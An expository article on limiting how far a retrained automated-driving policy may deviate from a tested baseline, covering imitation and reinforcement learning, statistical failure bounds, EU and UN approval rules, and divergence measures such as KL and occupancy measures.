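# Bounding how far a learned driving policy may deviate from a certified baseline

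## What it means to keep a driving policy close to a baseline

A driving policy is the rule an automated car uses to choose its actions from what it observes. Developers test a policy before they trust it on public roads, then keep training it to fix slow or awkward driving. This training produces a new policy, but the test results are from the old one. One response is a deviation limit, which restricts how far the new policy (the learned policy) may depart from the old one (the baseline).

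A car might hesitate at unprotected turns, where it must cross oncoming traffic that isn't stopped by a signal. Its makers have documented the policy's behavior over many test drives. The car takes nine-second gaps in the oncoming traffic, but takes seven-second gaps only 2 times in 100, so a queue builds up behind it. The team wants to raise that to 60 times in 100 without discarding the evidence from those drives.

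Those figures are illustrative, but the complaint is old. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) relayed reports from Chandler, Arizona, that neighbours of the robotaxi company Waymo had lost patience with its over-cautious vans, largely because of one unprotected left turn near the company's base. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), Waymo confirmed that it had programmed its cars to be more assertive because passive cars can disrupt traffic. The same article relays examples of illegal U-turns and of cars rolling through stop signs. Nobody can tell from the hesitant cars' safety record whether more assertive cars are as safe.

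The team's test drives include many turns into nine-second gaps but hardly any into seven-second gaps, so the team has the least data where the new policy will behave differently. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) describe the general problem in *SPoRt*, which presents a method for adapting an already safe policy to a new task. A statistical guarantee relies on samples collected while one policy was in control. A different policy produces samples from a different distribution, so the guarantee does not transfer directly.

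### How a policy comes to drive

A modern policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities instead of a single command. For example, the policy in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes in the car's own speed and destination, up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and up to 128 pieces of nearby road. Ten times a second, it assigns probabilities to small movements forward, sideways and in heading. Larger systems work from camera images and output a planned path. If we treat each gap in traffic as a single decision, the hesitant car's policy assigns a 2 percent probability to taking a seven-second gap, and retraining is meant to change that probability.

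Most developers begin with imitation learning. They record what human drivers observed and did, then adjust the network until it gives high probability to the drivers' actions, which is called behaviour cloning. Demonstrations capture knowledge that nobody knows how to write down, such as how far to creep into a junction before committing to the turn. But the recordings are fixed, and a policy that matches them well can still drive badly once it is in control, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, points out.

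When a policy predicts actions on a recording, a small error has only a small effect, and the next observation is the same regardless. In closed loop, the car's actions change what it observes next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine driving policies, gives the example of a slight drift from the lane centre that builds up until the car leaves the road. The human drivers seldom drifted, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

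Cornelisse and colleagues measured how large the difference can be by training policies to imitate human drivers, using between ten minutes and thirty hours of data. The best policy's choices were within five steps of the human's, on a finely divided scale of movements, about 95 percent of the time. But when it controlled one car among replayed traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 67 percent of scenarios, each built from a nine-second recording. A policy trained on half an hour of data was within five steps 87 percent of the time and completed 37 percent of scenarios.

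In the worst case, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the imitator's shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the length of the task. A drive ten times as long has ten times as many chances for a mistake, and each mistake spoils about ten times as much driving if the policy never recovers, so the total loss is about a hundred times as large. Without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids this, even one that can query the expert along the way. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially, even when the system being controlled is stable, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoids this exponential growth. Both results describe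 worst cases, but they explain why few developers rely on imitation alone.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own driving, usually in a simulator, instead of requiring it to match recorded actions. A program gives what happens a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more probable. Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward: plus one for reaching the destination, minus one for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. Their policies collected 20 billion steps of simulated experience, or roughly 63 years of driving. Training takes more computation for policies that work from camera images, because the simulator has to render every view. *OPTED* (2026) gets around this by training a teacher without rendering and then having the camera-based policy copy the teacher in the situations that the policy itself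 reaches. According to the same paper, nobody had yet demonstrated reinforcement learning for end-to-end driving models at the scale that superhuman driving would need.

A reward is a proxy objective, a score that training maximises in place of real-world safety. Under the plain reward above, a car that forces an oncoming driver to brake hard and then arrives undamaged earns the same +1 as a car that waited. Trained on that reward alone, the policy learned to drive fast and thread through narrow gaps. The team with the hesitant car faces the same hazard. It might reward each second saved at a junction and subtract a large amount for a crash. If the oncoming cars in its simulator always brake in time, the learned policy will come to rely on that braking.

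### Refinement within a neighbourhood

Yang and colleagues call any refinement after the imitation stage "post-training". The training signal may come from a stronger teacher, comparisons between better and worse behaviour, or a reward. They describe all the methods that alter the policy as searching a neighbourhood around the imitation-trained policy for one that does better on the new signal. Many methods add a penalty for distance from a reference policy.

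The neighbourhood is a good picture, but the survey's notation draws it around the network's parameters (the numbers inside the network), while what matters at a junction is how the car behaves. A tiny change to the parameters may make the car go instead of wait at one kind of turn, while a large change may leave all its actions the same. A limit meant to protect safety evidence therefore has to compare the actions that the learned policy and the baseline take given the same observation.

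The other caution is that there are different reasons for staying close to the baseline. In the survey's account, the reference helps training succeed by keeping the policy from drifting and losing the competence it gained from human examples. The team with the examined car wants its test results to remain valid as the policy changes. A limit tight enough to preserve competence may be much too loose to keep those results valid.

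Deviation limits come in three forms, two of which are penalties and caps. A penalty, which Cornelisse and colleagues use, subtracts from the training objective when the policy deviates from the baseline. If the seconds saved at junctions add more to the objective than the penalty subtracts, training will still push the seven-second turn to 60 percent. A cap is a limit that the policy cannot exceed, however large the reward. Cloete and colleagues cap each action's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the baseline. With a multiple of two, the hesitant car could go at most 4 times in 100.

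A restriction lets the policy differ from the baseline only in certain situations. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) changes behaviour only where the original policy is heading into danger and a different action can still bring the car back to safety, because indiscriminate retraining may damage abilities that needed no repair. This rule would do little for the hesitant car, because waiting at a junction is not unsafe. The team would have to specify that the policy may differ at unprotected turns.

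In the example, the probability of one action rises thirtyfold, from 2 in 100 to 60 in 100. A cap loose enough to allow this also permits many other changes, unless the team confines the change to a few situations. But if the cap is tight enough to keep the old evidence relevant, the car stays about as hesitant as before.

### Three questions that sound alike

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the policy stayed close to the baseline, whether it became no less safe, and whether it became safer.

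Closeness is the easiest to check, because it only requires showing both policies the same observations and comparing the probabilities they assign to actions, with no crash data. Cornelisse and colleagues made this comparison throughout training. The learned policy stayed near the copy of human driving when deviation was penalized, but otherwise moved steadily away from it. However, unprotected turns make up a small part of most drives, so a policy can score as close to its baseline on average and still behave quite differently on those turns.

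Saying that a learned policy is no less safe than the baseline is a claim about risk, so it needs either new evidence on the learned policy or an argument that extends the baseline's risk figure to it. A test without crashes is weak evidence. Suppose the baseline crashes in 1 turn out of 10,000 and the learned policy in 5 out of 10,000. If each is tested on 1,000 turns, more likely than not neither will crash.

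Calling a policy safer requires naming a risk and showing that it fell. Cornelisse and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the penalty. They used half an hour of human driving data for the baseline and tested each policy among replayed human traffic.

| Result among replayed human traffic | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions (the controlled car caused the contact) | 2.1% | 0.7% |
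| Drives that left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Drives completed without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Whether the penalty made the policy safer depends on the measure. With the penalty, the policy had a third as many at-fault collisions and no change in clean drives, but it left the road more often. The remaining collisions were also milder on average, which none of these rows measures.

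The table compares two learned policies with each other, but a learned policy can also perform very differently from its own baseline. The baseline fitted to half an hour of data completed 37 percent of its drives cleanly, while the policy held close to it completed about 97 percent. This is encouraging for retraining a car, but it also shows that closeness alone does not ensure safety. Modest changes in action probabilities improved a bad baseline here because the reward favored better driving, and similarly modest changes could make a good baseline worse.

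A policy can resemble human driving more closely than another and still cause more collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving data. It scored higher than their own policy on a standard measure of resemblance to human driving (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused collisions in 1.6 percent of drives, more than twice their policy's rate.

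### What the baseline usually is

The hesitant car example assumes an examined policy, which most published experiments lack. Their reference policy is an imitation-trained model that researchers freeze and measure deviation from. *SimWAM* (2026), a typical case, trains its policy to stay close to a frozen imitation policy, but constrains it less along the direction of travel so that speed can change more freely than path. This would suit the hesitant car, but it doesn't show whether the frozen policy was safe. The baselines of Cornelisse and colleagues were clearly unsafe, failing between a third and three quarters of short simulated drives. Cloete and colleagues come closer to an examined baseline, since they first run the base policy many times and derive an upper bound on the probability that it breaks a stated safety condition. But their task is to reach a goal within a time limit while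 avoiding hazards, which is very different from driving on a city street.

A developer would have to do much more before calling a baseline certified. The UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes what such rules require. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the system is built. It also assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk under those conditions. Auditors examine how the company manages safety, and monitoring continues after release. In the European Union, an authority approves the vehicle before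 sale, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. The approval concerns that identified software, so a retrained policy is different software however close it stays to the old one. A deviation limit can be part of the argument for approving the new version, but it cannot extend the old approval by itself.

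## Establishing what has been shown about the baseline

A deviation limit can extend a claim about the baseline to the learned policy only if someone has shown that the claim holds for the baseline. "The hesitant car is safe" is too vague to use this way. A usable claim includes a definition of failure, the conditions under which the car drove, an upper bound on its failure rate, and the team's confidence in that bound.

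The safety condition defines what counts as failure, and a program must be able to check it from a recording of the drive. Cloete and colleagues write their condition in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must always or eventually happen, and score each run zero or above only if it obeyed the rule. "No collisions", the obvious condition for the hesitant car, does not count hard braking by oncoming drivers, and neither does the plain reward.

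The European Commission's rules for approving automated driving systems contain a stricter condition for unprotected turns. Oncoming traffic should not have to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the car may still turn, provided that the oncoming vehicle can stop before the crossing point when its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the oncoming vehicle must therefore be at least about 3.8 seconds away from that point.

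Suppose the hesitant car needs three seconds to clear the oncoming lane. A seven-second gap then leaves four seconds, which just satisfies the condition. If the car takes 3.5 seconds, the same gap fails. A nine-second gap is enough in both cases. The baseline could have no recorded violations of this condition because it nearly always waits for gaps that leave plenty of room.

The claim holds only within the car's operational design domain, and EU rules require the car to detect when it reaches the limits of that domain. The failure rate also depends on the mix of drives within the domain. The same car might fail once in 5,000 drives on Sunday mornings and once in 500 at rush hour, so the test drives have to resemble the drives that the claim is about.

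### From clean drives to a probability

If the baseline breaks the safety condition in a fraction e of its drives, and the drives are independent, the probability that N drives in a row are all clean is (1 − e)^N. A baseline that fails in 1 percent of its drives will complete ten without a failure about 90 percent of the time, so ten clean drives prove little. It will complete 1,000 without a failure only about 4 times in 100,000.

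After N clean drives, the team can therefore state that the violation probability is at most e, with confidence

1 − (1 − e)^N.

Cloete and colleagues take this result from the scenario approach, a method for drawing guarantees from random samples. The team chooses β, the chance of being wrong that it will accept, and then solves (1 − e)^N = β for e. This gives e = 1 − β^(1/N), which is very nearly ln(1/β)/N for large N.

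With 10,000 clean drives and β = 10^-7, the logarithm is about 16.1, so e is about 0.0016, or one drive in 620. At the more usual 95 percent confidence, e would be about 0.0003. Reducing the chance of being wrong from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 million therefore raises the bound only about fivefold. Halving e at the same confidence takes twice as many drives.

The confidence level of 99.99999 percent means that a policy with a violation probability above 0.0016 would complete 10,000 drives without a violation less than once in 10 million attempts. It is not the probability that the baseline is safe.

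Real policies sometimes fail during testing, and the team doesn't have to throw the evidence away when that happens. If k of the N drives broke the condition, the bound is the value of e that solves

β = Σ C(N, i) · e^i · (1 − e)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i drives out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations if the true violation probability is e. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for clean drives. For 10,000 drives and β = 10^-7, the bounds are:

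| Violations in 10,000 drives | Observed rate | Upper bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |
| 45 | 0.0045 | 0.0090 |

The last row is close to Cloete and colleagues' case. They ran their base policy about 10,000 times in a simulator and obtained a bound of 0.009 at this confidence, which corresponds to about 45 failures. When they tested the same policy on only 1,000 runs, the bound rose to about 0.025 because they had less evidence.

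The formula assumes that the drives are independent samples of one fixed policy. Ten thousand passes through one junction in one week share weather and many commuters, so they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent drives. If engineers change the policy after a failure, the count starts again.

The bound also averages over all the situations that arose in the drives. Suppose each of the hesitant car's 10,000 clean drives included one unprotected turn, and in 200 of them the car took a seven-second gap. The bound for all the turns is 0.0016, but the bound for the seven-second turns alone is 0.077, or about 1 in 13, at the same confidence. When the learned policy meets a seven-second gap, it will take it thirty times as often as the hesitant car does.

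European approval rules partly address this problem. The European Commission requires evidence that the system doesn't raise the risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A team that treated seven-second turns as a separate scenario would need more evidence on them before approving even the baseline's occasional attempts.

### Deaths are too rare to count

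The same arithmetic gives very long distances when the safety condition is that nobody dies. Chow, Richmond and colleagues write in *Certified Control* that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND. For 95 percent confidence, the distance driven without a death has to be about three times the average distance between deaths, which comes to 275 million miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

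By this standard, 10,000 clean drives are very little evidence. If each drive is ten miles long, human drivers have a fatal crash on about one drive in 10 million. The bound of 0.0016 is 16,000 times higher than that rate. The car may be far safer than its bound, but there are too few drives to establish that.

The European Commission suggests an indicative target of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify other measures. Showing at 95 percent confidence that a policy meets this target by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would need 34 years. A much larger fleet could finish sooner, but only if nobody changed the policy in the meantime.

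A team needs less data if it counts events more common than deaths, such as collisions or turns that force others to brake. It then needs a reason to believe that the rate of these events tracks the rate of deaths, because a policy could halve its minor scrapes in car parks and still become more dangerous at fast junctions.

Chow and colleagues discuss the safety case as an alternative to statistical testing. Engineers establish that a skyscraper will stand by arguing from its structure and the forces it will meet, rather than by building hundreds of copies and counting how many fall. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this approach lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, but engineers widely accept it for preventing catastrophe. It suits a neural network less well than a building, since nobody has a comparable theory of why the network selects "go" or "wait". In practice, a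 safety case for a learned policy has to rely heavily on test results.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 10,000 turns overnight, repeat rare situations as often as the team likes, and let the policy crash without hurting anyone. This makes it practical to run enough turns to establish the scenario bound, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. If the simulated oncoming drivers always brake in time, 10,000 turns without a crash are mostly evidence of those drivers' braking.

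To apply the figure to real roads, the team must assume that the simulator produces failures about as often as real driving does. Physical tests can check this for common events but are weakest for rare ones. A few hundred turns on a test track may confirm that simulated cars accelerate and brake correctly, but they won't show how often real oncoming drivers are looking at their phones.

Under European rules, an approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness physical tests. The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical ones and show that the simulator is valid for the scenario concerned. The European Commission lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it fits the purpose. According to Sidley, the draft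 global rules would also let authorities ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests to back up simulated evidence.

### What "certified" means in law

Researchers use the word "certified" loosely. In the subtitle of Cloete and colleagues' paper, it refers to a statistical bound on a simulated robot. For Chow and colleagues, a certificate is a bundle of sensor readings that shows a proposed action is safe. A small monitoring program checks the certificate before the car acts. Neither kind of certificate involves a public authority. Most imitation-trained baselines in driving research lack even a statistical bound.

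The European Union's approval before sale is called type approval because it covers a type of vehicle, not each individual car. For automated driving, the authority reviews the manufacturer's safety documentation, makes spot checks and runs tests on a track and on the road. The certificate for the manufacturer's safety management lasts at most three years. The rules define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Approval means the remaining risk is acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

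These approvals still cover only vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated parking. Manufacturers have relied on an exemption that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment is a step toward lifting that limit, starting with automated parking.

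The UN regulation on automated driving systems will create a similar approval that countries can recognise across borders, but it isn't yet in force. After the world forum's vote in June 2026, a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of those countries object.

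The new UN regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an approval authority reviews the safety case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The regulation doesn't specify how to measure such a driver. A proposed text in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would have each manufacturer explain its own method, with no method presumed better than another.

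In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. This self-certification is evidence about a driving policy only as far as those standards cover driving behaviour. The UN forum has prepared a parallel set of rules, called a global technical regulation, that can also work in countries with self-certification. The US representative announced plans at a January 2026 meeting to publish the draft for public comment, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

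None of these procedures automatically produces the violation probability needed to set a deviation limit. An authority judges whether the evidence is good enough, and different manufacturers may satisfy it with different kinds of evidence. An approved baseline may therefore have no such probability, though even an unapproved research policy may have one. A team that wants to carry a violation probability over to a new policy has to find it in its own test results, along with the safety condition it refers to and its confidence level.

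### When the software changes

A retrained policy usually reaches the car as a software update. UN Regulation 156, which the EU rules apply to automated driving, requires manufacturers to have a process for managing updates. In Lexploria's copy of the text, the manufacturer must assess whether an update changes entries in the approval file, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval.

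The team retraining the hesitant car couldn't easily call the change minor. Under the amended EU rules, deciding when to begin a manoeuvre is one of the functions of an automated driving system, and the retraining is meant to change that decision. The old tests also included so few seven-second turns that the team would have trouble arguing that the results cover a car that makes such turns routinely.

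Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, illustrates the procedure with an update that affects an approved steering system. The manufacturer informs the approval authority and files a new information document, in which the software identification number changes from 0023 to 0024. If the authority approves the new software, it issues an extension of the existing certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have to start again. Owners can then install the update.

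The evidence required for that decision depends on what changed. Under the EU rules for some new approvals that distinguish between software versions, the manufacturer and authority should avoid repeating tests where possible. A deviation limit could help them do this. If the learned policy provably acts as the baseline did everywhere except at unprotected turns, the team has a good argument for concentrating new tests on those turns. The argument is much weaker if the policy only stays close to the baseline on average.

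Neither Regulation 156 nor the EU rules set a numerical limit, such as a bound on KL divergence or the policy ratio, on how far driving behaviour may change before old evidence stops counting. The UN working group on automated driving lists "system updates and thresholds" among its future tasks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and another UN group may propose a classification of updates made after registration. Until one of these efforts produces a threshold, a manufacturer can choose its own numerical deviation limit, but it has to justify that limit to the authority.

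A numerical threshold would be convenient for developers but hard to choose well. Driving 20 centimetres closer to a cyclist might barely change a general measure of deviation and still matter a great deal. The current rules avoid this problem by relying on judgement, so manufacturers can't know in advance how much retraining an authority will accept without new tests.

### How the evidence expires

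The evidence for the baseline can stop applying even if nobody changes the software. The bound of Cloete and colleagues holds only while the distribution of starting situations and the way the world responds to actions stay the same. Neither assumption holds indefinitely for a car on public roads.

Moving to a new city changes how probable each starting situation is. If none is more than twice as probable in the new city as in the old one, and everything else stays the same, the bound at most doubles, from 0.0016 to 0.0032. But if only the new city has tram crossings, the probability of starting at one rises from zero, which no multiple can account for. The old drives therefore provide no bound for drives that start at a tram crossing.

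A new vehicle responds differently to the policy's commands. The same command to accelerate makes a heavy van turn more slowly than a small car, so a gap that left four seconds to spare may leave three. Different cameras, or the same cameras mounted higher, also change what the policy observes. The European Commission requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, and those changes are subject to further assessment. Such a change can raise the risk more than a new mix of starting situations, because a difference in how the vehicle or traffic responds can add risk at every step of a drive.

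Traffic can change even if the company changes nothing. A new housing estate can bring more cyclists, or a lower speed limit can alter the gaps between vehicles. Other drivers may also learn that the automated car always waits, begin to cut in front of it, and stop expecting it to turn. Its occasional turns would then be more dangerous than they were during testing. European manufacturers must therefore monitor their systems in service and have processes for dealing with new traffic scenarios and worn sensors.

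Expired evidence is a particular problem for deviation limits because measuring the deviation does not reveal it. The team may find that the learned policy and the baseline assign the same probabilities to every action in the new city, so the deviation is zero and within the cap. But if nobody has measured the baseline's risk at tram crossings, the learned policy's risk there is also unknown.

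## Choosing how to measure deviation

Limiting deviation requires a way to measure it, and different measures can give very different numbers for the same change. Some measures compare the probabilities that two policies assign to actions. Others compare the paths the policies plan, the situations they lead to, or the parameters of their networks.

### Comparing action probabilities

Take one situation, in which the learned policy chooses action a with probability π(a) and the baseline chooses it with probability b(a). The commonest measure is the KL divergence of the learned policy from the baseline:

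KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/b(a)), summed over all actions.

KL(π‖b) is the average log-ratio of the learned policy's probabilities to the baseline's, taken over the actions that the learned policy takes. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policies are identical. It is large if the learned policy often does things that the baseline almost never did. Swapping the policies gives KL(b‖π), which averages over the baseline's actions and is large if the learned policy has almost stopped doing things that the baseline often did.

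Papers differ on which direction of the KL divergence to penalise. Language-model training usually penalises KL(π‖b), as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Cornelisse and colleagues penalise KL(b‖π). This mainly keeps their policy doing what the human drivers did, and does less to stop it from adding new behaviour.

Three other measures use the same probabilities:

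- Total variation, ½ Σ |π(a) − b(a)|, is the most by which the policies can differ in the probability of any set of actions.
- Chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a) · (π(a)/b(a) − 1), averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm.
- The maximum policy ratio is the largest value of π(a)/b(a), so it depends only on the action whose probability rose by the largest factor.

Suppose the baseline takes a dangerous action, such as pulling out right in front of another car, with probability 10^-6 at each decision. Retraining raises this to 10^-3. If we treat all other actions as one, the KL divergence of the learned policy from the baseline is

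0.001 · ln(1,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

The car makes ten decisions a second, so it used to do this about once every 28 hours of driving and now does it once every 100 seconds. The table compares this change with the one the hesitant car's team wants.

| Measure | Dangerous action, from 10^-6 to 10^-3 | Seven-second turn, from 2% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖b) | 0.0059 nats | 1.68 nats |
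| KL(b‖π) | 0.0010 nats | 0.81 nats |
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 17 |
| Maximum policy ratio | 1,000 | 30 |

Only the maximum ratio ranks the dangerous change as the larger one. By KL(π‖b), the wanted change is 285 times as large.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why chi-squared divergence reacts more strongly than KL to rare actions. Both are averages of a function of the log-ratio, but the function grows linearly for KL and exponentially for chi-squared. For the dangerous action, the function equals 6.9 for KL and 999 for chi-squared. Since the learned policy takes that action once in 1,000 decisions, it adds about 0.007 to the KL divergence and about 1 to the chi-squared divergence.

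### What an average KL permits

A KL limit loose enough to allow the desired turn would also allow the dangerous action far too often. Under a limit of 1.68 nats in a single situation, the learned policy could take that action about 15 percent of the time, while the baseline takes it one time in a million.

Averaging over a whole drive makes this worse. A ten-minute drive contains 6,000 decisions, so a limit of 0.01 nats per decision allows 60 nats per drive. Taking an action with certainty when the baseline gives it a one-in-a-million chance uses ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The learned policy could do this four times in every drive and stay within the limit if it matched the baseline the rest of the time. If the limit were instead an average chi-squared divergence of 0.01, using the whole drive's allowance on one decision would raise the action's probability to only about 0.8 percent.

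KL is better at measuring general change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a network forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a small network to classify digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much worse it had become at clothing. KL(b‖π), measured only on the digits, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In language models it accounted for 71 percent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models, with a correlation of 0.52, and a larger KL did not always come with more forgetting.

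Even the stronger result is about average performance on many test questions. A driving policy could keep its average performance and still become much more likely to take one particular dangerous action.

### Metres and network parameters

If a system outputs a planned path, developers can measure deviation in metres. They take the distance between the two plans at each time step and average it:

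(1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − y_t‖, summed over time steps t = 1 to T,

where x_t and y_t are the positions in the two plans. Half a metre is easier to picture than 0.03 nats, but this average treats half a metre along an empty lane the same as half a metre into the next one.

Average distance between paths can also hide a large change in collisions. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRFT*, fine-tuned a path planner with a penalty for collisions. On recorded scenes, the collision rate of its plans fell from 0.15 to 0.05 percent, while their average distance from the human driver's path went from 0.47 to 0.48 metres. Because these distances are measured from the human's path, the fine-tuned planner may have moved more than a centimetre from the original planner. For example, two plans half a metre from the human's path, on opposite sides, are a metre apart.

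Comparing single plans also hides changes in probability. Suppose the hesitant car always outputs its most probable plan. As the probability of taking a seven-second gap rises from 2 to 49 percent, the plan remains "wait" and the measured distance remains zero. At 51 percent, the plan switches to one that extends several metres into the junction.

Parameter distance, ‖θ − θ_b‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two networks' parameters. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of this distance as a penalty while a one-tenth-scale car learns to follow a line. The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, because the car keeps learning from a single environment.

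Penalising the size of the change in parameters takes little compute and needs no driving data, but the penalty can be large even when behaviour has not changed, for example if two of the network's internal units swap places along with their connections. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the size of the parameter change did not consistently track forgetting.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

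The probability measures above compare the policies in a given situation but do not account for how a small difference in actions changes the situations that follow.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has a margin of 0.85 metres on each side. Near the lane centre, the baseline draws the car's sideways speed from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s. The learned policy has the same standard deviation, but its mean is 0.13 m/s to the left and it never corrects the resulting drift. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², which here is 0.13²/(2 × 0.5²), or 0.034 nats.

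The two policies are hard to tell apart at any one moment. Over time, the random variation mostly cancels out because it goes left as often as right, while the drift accumulates and uses up the 0.85-metre margin in about 6.5 seconds.

One response is to add up the deviation over time. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, do this for systems that move continuously under random noise. If the noise is the same under both policies, the KL divergence between their distributions of whole paths is

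½ · E[∫ ‖(f − f_b)/σ‖² dt],

where f and f_b are the average motions under the learned policy and the baseline, and σ is now the strength of the continuous noise. For the drifting car, with ten independent decisions a second and the baseline's mean speed still zero, this comes to 0.34 nats per second, or 2.2 nats by the time the car reaches the line. A team that sets a KL limit therefore has to specify whether it applies per decision, per second or per drive.

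The total still does not show where the car ends up. If the learned policy alternated between drifting left for one second and right for the next, the total after 6.5 seconds would be the same 2.2 nats, but the drift would never move the car more than 13 centimetres from its starting position in the lane.

Comparing occupancy measures does distinguish these cases. Laidlaw and colleagues define a policy's occupancy measure as

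μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)], summed over all time steps t.

The term 1(…) equals one when the car is in situation s and takes action a, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number below one, gives later moments less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure add up to one. The formulas for KL, total variation and chi-squared then apply to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities.

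Suppose the baseline's position varies around the lane centre with a spread of 0.2 metres. It is then over the left-hand line at about 1 moment in 100,000. The drifting car crosses that line within seconds, so its occupancy measure is very different from the baseline's. The car that drifts left and then right mostly stays where the baseline does.

Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment. Their training objective rewarded a policy for saving money on insulin, and the policy learned to give slightly less. Its action probabilities stayed close to the baseline's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. They also prove a link between occupancy divergence and true reward that does not hold for divergence between action probabilities.

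Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancies when there is only one decision, such as a chatbot giving one answer to one prompt. The two KL divergences are also equal, after suitable scaling, when a model writes text one token at a time, because each partial text can arise in only one way. Driving differs from both cases because other road users are unpredictable and many sequences of actions lead to the same state. The success of action-level KL in language models is therefore weak evidence that it will be enough for a car.

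An occupancy comparison also depends on how the team describes each situation. If the description leaves out the speed of oncoming traffic, the comparison cannot show that the car has started turning in front of faster vehicles.

### Whose situations to average over

An average of action comparisons depends on which situations it includes. Cornelisse and colleagues average over the situations the learned policy reaches rather than those in the human recordings. For the hesitant car, this choice could determine whether the team notices a problem.

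The baseline nearly always waits, so its recordings contain few moments from the middle of a seven-second turn. If the learned policy sometimes braked halfway across the oncoming lane, the average deviation over those recordings would barely increase, however dangerous the braking was.

Averaging the deviation over the situations the learned policy encounters would include those moments. But an imitation-trained baseline may choose poorly in situations its recordings rarely cover, and staying close to it there gives little protection. For the drifting car, the average would rise near the line only if the baseline has learned to steer back towards the centre.

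Either average can still hide a change at unprotected turns, because those turns make up little of most drives. The team can avoid this by reporting deviation at those turns separately, with one average over the baseline's turns and another over the learned policy's.

### Calculating the numbers

If both policies output normal distributions, a formula gives the KL divergence exactly:

KL(π‖b) = ln(σ_b/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (m_π − m_b)²)/(2σ_b²) − ½,

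where m and σ are each policy's mean and spread. For independent actions such as steering and acceleration, the program adds the results.

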